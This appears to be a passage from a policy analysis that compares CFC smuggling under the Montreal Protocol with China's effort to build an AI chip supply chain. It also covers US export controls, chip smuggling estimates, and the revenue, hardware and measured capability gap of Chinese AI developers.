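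Russia was the first main source of smuggled CFCs. Brokers bought newly made Russian CFCs, labelled them as recycled and shipped them through Europe with papers naming a buyer in Latin America or the Caribbean, but the cargo stayed in the United States. American officials estimated that 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 entered the country illegally in 1994 and 1995. One shipping company in Florida brought in more than 3,000 tonnes.

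China later replaced Russia as the source of smuggled CFCs. The German company Taifun imported 650 tonnes of Chinese CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons over three years, telling customers that the chemicals came from old German military stocks. A Belgian buyer became suspicious of the Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the contents tested, which showed they were too pure to have been recycled. If Taifun sold all the CFCs at $35 a kilogram, it earned about $21 million more than they would have cost in China. A court gave its director a two-year suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000.

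Estimates of the total vary widely, as one would expect of a trade that people were hiding:

| Market | Tonnes a year | Estimate reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, mid-1990s | 10,000–20,000 | Environmental Investigation Agency |
| World, mid-1990s | 20,000 | Clark and Newman |
| World, mid-1990s | up to 38,000 | EFCTC |

The highest figure comes from *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, published by EFCTC, a trade body for refrigerant makers, which lose sales to smugglers. In 1997 the Environmental Investigation Agency itself had given a lower range for Europe, 6,000 to 10,000 tons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Many Nations Circumventing Ban on CFCs, Environmental Group Says*. Clark and Newman's 20,000 tonnes was more than 12 per cent of world production at the time, a share consistent with UNEP's total for 1997.

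Smuggling was therefore large compared with the remaining CFC production, but small compared with the amount industrialised countries had cut. Twenty thousand tonnes is about 2 per cent of that cut, and EFCTC's figure is 4 per cent. Adding these amounts to the 6 per cent above could count the same CFCs twice, because Russian and Chinese makers may have reported the smuggled CFCs as ordinary production.

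The treaty's drafters had not expected a black market. Members did not agree to require import and export licences until 1997, and only 63 of them had ratified that amendment by October 2001. The United States acted sooner. A joint task force of customs, the FBI and other agencies began work in 1995, and American courts convicted 119 people of smuggling between 1998 and mid-2003. But as long as some countries could legally make CFCs, smugglers had a supply. In the Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling* (1997), Jim Vallette, a trade analyst who worked for environmental groups, said that continuing production was the underlying problem, since smugglers adapted to every kind of enforcement.

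When the freeze for Article 5 countries began in 1999, CFC smuggling spread to them. India had a 54 per cent import tax to protect its CFC makers, while neighbouring Nepal charged about 5 per cent. Traders shipped CFCs to Nepal, mostly from European plants that could still produce for developing countries, then smuggled the cylinders into India in sacks and handcarts and undercut Indian producers. About 880 tonnes entered India this way between early 1999 and March 2000, equal to 12 per cent of the country's annual use.

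### Two readings of the shift

On one reading, concentration among CFC producers did not last. DuPont, ICI and the other leading firms of 1986 could not stop Chinese and Indian companies from copying a sixty-year-old process. An agreement that covered only the original producing countries would have controlled 95 per cent of production in 1986 but 30 per cent in 1997.

Control of CFC production passed to different governments but remained concentrated. Measured by country, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) rose slightly, from 1,395 in 1986 to about 1,540 in 1997. With the European Community counted as one producer, it fell from about 2,780 to 1,850. Four treaty members accounted for 90 per cent of production in 1986, compared with seven in 1997: China, the Community, India, Russia, Brazil, South Korea and Mexico.

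The other reading is that the treaty survived the spread of production beyond the original few producers because its members could pay the new ones to take part. China and India had both joined by 1992, well before the industrialised countries finished closing their plants. Their production then grew under a schedule with an end date, and the Fund later paid China to close its CFC plants ahead of that date. Legal production ended, but the illegal Chinese CFC-11 discovered in 2018 showed that lasting compliance was not guaranteed (Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal trade in refrigerants* describes the case).

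The second reading fits the volumes better, but it depends on conditions that had little to do with the number of producers. Zhao and Ortolano note that compliance cost China little and had only a modest effect on its economy, especially with the Fund's help. Refrigerator makers could sell the same product with a different gas, and doing so gave them access to foreign customers. Rich countries could therefore offer China more than CFCs were worth to it. A government that sees frontier AI as a source of military and economic strength would want much more in return for giving it up, and money might not be enough.

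## Whether China is building a second chip supply chain

China became the world's largest CFC producer by copying a sixty-year-old process. Its companies are now trying to copy every step of the AI chip supply chain, from chip design to EUV lithography. In the first half of 2026, they supplied at least 47 per cent of the accelerators shipped in China. But the largest of them, Huawei, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, according to Epoch AI, and many of its chips still contain foreign parts.

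### Designing the chips

In China, as elsewhere, design is the easiest part of the chip supply chain to enter. Huawei leads with its Ascend series, followed by Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon. Newer companies are growing quickly. Moore Threads had revenue of $257 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to the state-run Global Times (*China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, 2026).

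Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. At the 4-bit precision that developers often use to run finished models, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects this ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027. The first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is due in late 2028.

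*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei now expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is also smaller relative to price. If the best version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch assumes, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as many operations and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

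Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and it plans one with 8,192. In a system that large, distant chips share congested links, so the sum of all the chips' speeds overstates the system's performance. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

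### Printing finer patterns with older machines

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to pattern a layer of the chip in several passes to print lines finer than the 43-nanometre half-pitch of a single DUV exposure.

The simplest method is to print lines at twice the intended spacing, etch them, coat the wafer again and print a second set in the gaps. This halves the half-pitch to about 21 nanometres. The second set must fall exactly halfway between the lines of the first, because an error of a few nanometres makes one gap too narrow and the next too wide.

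Another method, self-aligned double patterning, avoids this problem. The foundry prints one set of temporary lines and covers them with a thin film. It then etches the film away except on the sides of the lines, and removes the lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood, which doubles the number of lines without a second exposure. Doing this twice brings the half-pitch down to about 11 nanometres, slightly finer than a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. But the walls form closed loops around the old lines, so the foundry needs more exposures to cut them apart. The method also works only for regular, parallel patterns.

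The losses from the extra passes add up. If a process needs 40 extra steps and each leaves 99.5 per cent of chips intact, the fraction that survives all of them is

0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82

so the extra steps alone destroy almost a fifth of the output. A layer that needs three exposures also takes about three times as long on the lithography machine, and the factory needs more machines for the same number of chips.

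SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase density by about 20 per cent, but TSMC is improving too, and Epoch AI expects it to keep its twofold lead until 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone processor made on N+3. The teardown showed that SMIC had improved density but remained well behind foreign foundries in efficiency.

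SMIC does not publish its yield, though Huawei's designs offer a clue. If defects are scattered evenly over a wafer, the share of working dies (individual pieces of silicon) is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, 26 per cent of the larger dies would work and 45 per cent of the smaller ones. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies for this reason. The change suggests that SMIC's yield is a problem, but not how large a problem.

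Demand for SMIC's chips is strong. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from China. Much of this revenue comes from older kinds of chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) considers SMIC's limited advanced capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability.

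### Memory

For Huawei, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably scarcer than SMIC's capacity. Before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for 1 million to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production for the year shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

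| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory without HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 per cent of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR to work without it, which leaves the chip with half the 910C's memory bandwidth. The 950PR is therefore better suited to processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, than to generating the answer, which requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly.

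The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the capacity it devotes to HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Its HBM is about two generations behind the leaders'. Epoch calculates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and that this will fall to 11 times as much in 2028. If CXMT expands as forecast, China will catch up faster in memory than in any other step of the supply chain.

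### A Chinese EUV machine

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. ASML took about thirteen years to go from its first prototypes to large-scale production. If Chinese engineers need half as long, they will reach that stage in the early 2030s, which fits Epoch AI's expectation that Chinese machines will not be ready until after 2030.

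For now, China's advanced chips depend on DUV lithography machines that came largely from ASML, so even the fully Chinese designs do not come from an independent supply chain. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

### Counting chips and counting computing power

The market research firm IDC counts the accelerators shipped in China. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports its figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) those for the first half of 2026:

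| Maker | Units in 2025 | Share in 2025 (%) | Share in first half of 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55 | 34 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20 | 28 |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7 | 7 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3 | 4 |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told AP that the company had about 95 per cent of the market before the export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Huang opposes the controls and has a reason to emphasise the loss, but Nvidia's share has clearly fallen. A 95 per cent share means an HHI of at least 9,025, whereas the 2026 shares give a little over 2,000, so China's accelerator market has become far less concentrated.

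The fall in Nvidia's shipments accounts for more of this change than the growth in Huawei's. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, about 533,000 (44 per cent) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000, so its increase offset at most about half of Nvidia's decline. To reach Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half.

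These figures treat every chip as equal. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.59 each. Nvidia's worldwide production of 5.9 million chips amounts to 23 million, or 3.9 each. Huawei's share of the two companies' combined output is

by units: 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 5.9) ≈ 20%

by computing power: 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 23) ≈ 3.7%

Within China the conversion is less certain, because Nvidia sells weaker chips there. As 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out, IDC does not say which products make up Nvidia's 34 per cent, or whether they include the most advanced ones. Huawei's 572,000 chips come to about 336,000 H100-equivalents. How this compares with Nvidia's sales depends entirely on the model:

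| If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were | H100-equivalents each | Nvidia's total | Huawei's total as % of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 102,000 | 330 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 678,000 | 50 |
| B200 | about 2.5 | 1,700,000 | 20 |

Huawei sold 84 per cent as many chips as Nvidia. That figure overstates Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's if Nvidia's customers received H200s or anything better, and understates it if they received mostly H20s. IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia chips for 2025 is almost half of the 4.5 million that Epoch estimates Nvidia sold worldwide, so IDC probably includes many weaker cards that Epoch leaves out.

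The worldwide share is therefore the better guide to China's position. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese ownership at the end of 2025, just over 5 per cent, leaves out smuggled chips. A newer estimate from October 2026, based on customs records, is higher: about 10 per cent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. This estimate measures where chips are and not who owns them. Smuggled chips can explain most of the difference. China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own makers by the end of 2025, and Epoch's central estimate for smuggling is another 660,000:

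(1.2 + 0.66) ÷ (20 + 0.66) ≈ 9%

### Controls on finished chips

Nvidia responded to the export controls of October 2022 by designing weaker chips that stayed just inside the performance limits, and the US government tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which has fast memory but only about 15 per cent of an H100's computing power.

Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), at about $82,000 each. In the largest American smuggling case, the chips cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price, and smugglers typically charge one and a half to two times that. The comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it better at running models than at training them. Still, a customer who wanted to train models could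 get more than twice as much computing power for the same money on the black market.

In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but by then China had its own objections and restricted imports. The same thing happened with a better chip, the H200. The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for China. Exporters had to show that these sales would not reduce the supply for American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

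By then Beijing was pushing government agencies and companies to buy Chinese chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) reports that companies need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. H200 shipments stalled. The American and Chinese governments therefore both contributed to Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market, although Huang mostly blames one of them.

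Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permitted as of April 2026. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the investment firm Wing VC, says that a rule of 31 May 2026 closed this loophole by extending licensing to buyers abroad with Chinese parent companies. But a rule about buyers does not necessarily stop a Chinese developer from renting chips that someone else bought. In December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee was still citing reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

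### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts from the chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing from legal channels, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be false, then scales it up, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sells. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000, and combining them gives 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

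Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the missing chips. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the remaining 50,000 went to China. The assumed detection rate affects Epoch's estimate even more than these cases do, and Epoch considers any rate from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

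Trade records provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. On a much smaller scale, C4ADS (2026), a research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over seven months through companies without the proper credentials.

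On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export controls. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, which the Justice Department is also investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The testimony makes it hard to argue that little smuggling takes place, but it does not narrow Epoch's range.

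Smuggling weakens control over who gets chips, but it does not create a new producer. Almost every smuggled accelerator came from a TSMC factory, so an agreement that stopped TSMC from making accelerators would also cut off the smugglers, and only Chinese production could continue.

### Whether the controls delayed China or built its industry

The best evidence that the controls have delayed China is the Ascend 910C. Huawei built it with dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Without the controls it could have kept ordering both, but now it has to use a foundry with half the transistor density and a memory supplier two generations behind. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and still leave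 Huawei at about 11 per cent. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

McGuire uses similar figures to argue that the controls should stay. IFP, an American think tank, does the same and adds that China would probably create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the United States allowed. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports this prediction.

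Some argue that export controls created a rival supply chain by giving Chinese chipmakers customers. Before 2022, Chinese companies had little reason to buy slower Chinese chips with worse software. Now they have to, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to $12 billion this year. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) explains that large and certain demand lets companies cut costs, pay for research and justify bigger factories. Chinese developers who move their work to Huawei's Ascend chips also find software faults that Huawei can then fix, which is how Nvidia's software became so good.

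This growth could eventually matter for computing power as well as sales. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, 14 to 20 times as many as in 2026. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, forecasts that China will become self-sufficient in AI processors as early as 2027 or 2028. That is hard to reconcile with SMIC's density and CXMT's output, unless "self-sufficient" means having enough chips of any quality.

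The two views are largely about different controls. The limits on finished chips gave Chinese makers customers, while the limits on equipment and HBM restricted how many good chips they could make for them. So far the supply limits have had the larger effect on computing power. Whether the extra customers will outweigh them is a question about the next few years, and the two views predict different things:

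| Observation | If the controls mainly delay China | If they mainly built a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2028 with Chinese memory | About 1 million H100-equivalents | Several million |
| SMIC's best process before 2030 | No better than 5 nm | Better, or using Chinese EUV machines |
| Both governments allow free sales of Nvidia chips | Most customers return to Nvidia | Most stay with Huawei |
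| Sales outside China | Few | Many, to customers who could buy from Nvidia |

The earliest useful evidence should come in 2027, when the stockpile of foreign memory is gone. If engineers take apart that year's Ascend chips and find mostly Chinese HBM, and Huawei's output has not fallen, the case for delay will be weaker. SMIC's revenue and Huawei's share of the Chinese market would rise whichever view is right, so they will not settle the question.

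### The speed of entry compared with CFCs

China's CFC production grew a little more than fourfold in the eleven years after 1986, while Huawei nearly doubled its accelerator output in one year. But almost from the start, a tonne of Chinese CFC-12 cooled a refrigerator as well as a tonne from DuPont, which was what mattered to customers. By contrast, a Huawei Ascend chip from 2026 is still slower than an Nvidia chip from 2022, and Nvidia keeps improving.

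Western CFC makers closed their plants, whereas Nvidia and TSMC are expanding. Chinese chipmakers can therefore grow quickly and still have a small share of the world's computing power. An agreement that limited only the established suppliers would make China's share jump, even if China built no new factories.

Such an agreement would start from a position similar to the Montreal Protocol's. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators this year. If these match the average performance of Huawei's accelerators, they would be equivalent to about 1.25 million H100s, or 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Developing countries' share of CFC production in 1986 was about the same.

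Five per cent of CFC production did roughly five per cent of the damage, so the treaty could leave the producers responsible for that share until later. The danger from AI is not proportional to computing power in this way, because one developer needs only a small part of the world's chips to train a dangerous model. China's accelerator production for 2026 alone provides, on paper, more computing power than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

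## Chinese AI developers as new entrants

China's chipmakers are years behind Nvidia, but its AI developers are only months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, despite having much less computing power. They have relied mostly on Nvidia's chips. A plan to control frontier AI through the American developers would therefore fail if the Chinese developers could keep working without the American companies and nobody could stop them.

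### The companies and their income

In October 2026 Epoch AI published *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, a report on six leading developers. Together they earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, gives the report's figures for each company:

| Developer | Models | Annualised revenue ($ billion) | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
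| ByteDance | Doubao | 4.0 | Owner of TikTok |
| Alibaba | Qwen | 2.4 | Online retailer and cloud company |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM | 1.8 | Start-up, sells mainly to businesses |
| Moonshot | Kimi | 1.0 | Start-up, backed by Alibaba |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 1.0 | Start-up, founded with a hedge fund's money |
| MiniMax | MiniMax, Hailuo | 0.8 | Start-up, sells mainly to consumers |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover access to models through their clouds and leave out what AI adds to their advertising and retail sales. The smaller figures are rough. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports an estimate of $0.5 billion for DeepSeek.

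CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in November 2025 that more Chinese companies were reaching China's own AI frontier. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa describes big companies from other industries that now build language models from scratch, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

### What they train on

Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, looked for clues about chip use in what the six developers ask of applicants. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its models with Nvidia's CUDA software, so it clearly still runs them on Nvidia chips. Another ByteDance posting favoured people who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or Cambricon's chips. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese developers often run finished models on Chinese chips but rarely use those chips for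 the first and largest stage of training. The exceptions are small models, such as an image generator with 16 billion parameters (weights) that Z.ai trained entirely on Chinese hardware.

A month later there was a much larger exception. Fortune (2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Chinese chips. This is an advance after DeepSeek's failure with Huawei's hardware, but it has not yet changed the general pattern. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, also distinguishes the Chinese market as a whole from the largest training runs.

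The start-ups have far less computing power than their American competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The two start-ups' spending is known because they published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba are much richer, but they publish no comparable figures.

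The gap in new investment is smaller for the country as a whole. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025 and about 17 per cent of the American total. A chip shortage held some of them back. Tencent's investment trended down in 2025 because it could not get enough chips, while Alibaba designs its own and has better access to data centres abroad. Supply has since improved, and Nvidia's H200 chips began to arrive in August after sales to China had stalled.

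### Who pays

Private investors and the stock market pay for most of the start-ups' growth. According to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion (roughly $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. State funds and related institutions provided about a quarter of 2026's direct investment in Chinese AI, but 47 per cent of the investment in chips and servers. Rhodium Group expects additional state money to keep going to chips rather than developers. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, says Chinese developers have access to a tenth of the funds available to American ones.

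They need the money because they run large losses. In 2025 Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan on revenue of 724 million, or about 6.50 yuan for every yuan it earned, according to Fortune (2026).

Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to earn more. In August 2026 Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash at the same time as it released the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models and the companies that run them. A day later 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by mid-September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88 to 22 per cent in 20 days. According to 张's account of the Epoch report, DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models.

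Moonshot is trying to keep more of the money made from its models. Its licence for Kimi K3, a model it published in July, requires any company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model. It is unclear whether a court would enforce such a licence, because American copyright usually requires a human author, but an automated process produces the model's weights.

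### How far behind they are

The most careful public measurement is CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested the model in five fields: cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It then used a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that a model solves a task is

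p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, rescales the abilities into points, and looks for the date when an American model first reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, about as much as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. OpenAI's best model at the time of the test, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by

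3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only about two months old. Some of the difference comes from the choice of tests:

| Test | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 81 | 74 |
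| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 97 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | Mostly no | 79 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Drawn from a public platform | 71 | 32 |

The gap is 3 to 7 points on the first three tests and more than 30 on the two with hidden tasks. A developer can prepare a model for a published test, deliberately or not, because the questions and answers appear in its training data. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek V4 did worst on cybersecurity exercises from a public platform. The public tests in science and mathematics have also become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. GPT-5.5 scores 96 per cent, so a competitor at 90 looks close even though it makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

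The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the field. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American institutes ran together in July, a week after the model's release. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few models had managed before. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the browser software V8 into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could do with them.

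By October, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, was six to seven months behind the leaders. The gap is smaller on a broader set of mostly public benchmarks, on which Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Part of the improvement since April may be real, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is much newer than DeepSeek V4, but the two methods are too different to tell how much.

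These measurements compare models that outsiders can use. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger unreleased models, which makes their true lead longer. Chinese developers also have unreleased models, but outsiders do not know how good they are. Three to eight months is a fair range for the gap between public models in 2026, and the higher figures are more likely to hold for unfamiliar and dangerous tasks.

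### How they stay close with less hardware

Epoch AI's essay examines what could make up for Chinese developers' tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A technique can narrow the gap only if it helps companies with less computing power more than it helps their competitors.

New methods mostly fail this test. DeepSeek invented a way to compress what a model stores about the text it has already read. It also invented a way to train models by trial and error that uses less computation, because it compares several answers to the same question instead of training a second model to judge them. DeepSeek published both methods, so American developers can use them. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for the commission that advises Congress on China, notes that most leading Chinese laboratories have openly published details of their models. American developers publish less and have more chips for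 experiments, and OpenAI and Google made most of the field's largest discoveries.

New entrants do better by copying the leaders. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model to reason at length before answering, and several other developers had similar models within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its version, R1, and guesses that o1 needed ten times as many. Knowing that something is possible saves a company many failed experiments. But it still has to find out which details matter and train a new model, and the leaders advance in the meantime.

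The largest reduction in computing power probably comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model learns from millions of worked solutions, so its developer does not have to discover them by trial and error. DeepSeek published an experiment in which it trained models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen series on R1's outputs. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, solved 94.3 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with 97.3 per cent for R1, and 62.1 per cent of a set of difficult science questions, compared with 71.5 per cent. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still solved 83.9 per cent of the mathematics problems but only 33.8 per cent of the science questions. Distillation transfers narrow skills more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch AI thinks it can reduce the computing power a developer needs by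 a factor of several, but probably not tenfold.

American developers say that Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of theirs without permission, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this from DeepSeek, and Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with its Claude models. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek told the referees of its 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model was trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. This denial does not cover Claude or the other two companies. It also does not rule out indirect copying, which every developer now does because the web is full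 of AI-written text.

Renting chips abroad is the hardest of these methods to measure. Rhodium Group says that Chinese companies reach advanced chips through third countries, but gives no quantity. Wu and colleagues looked for foreign cloud computing in the job postings and found no mention of it. This is weak evidence either way, because a company using a legal loophole has little reason to advertise it.

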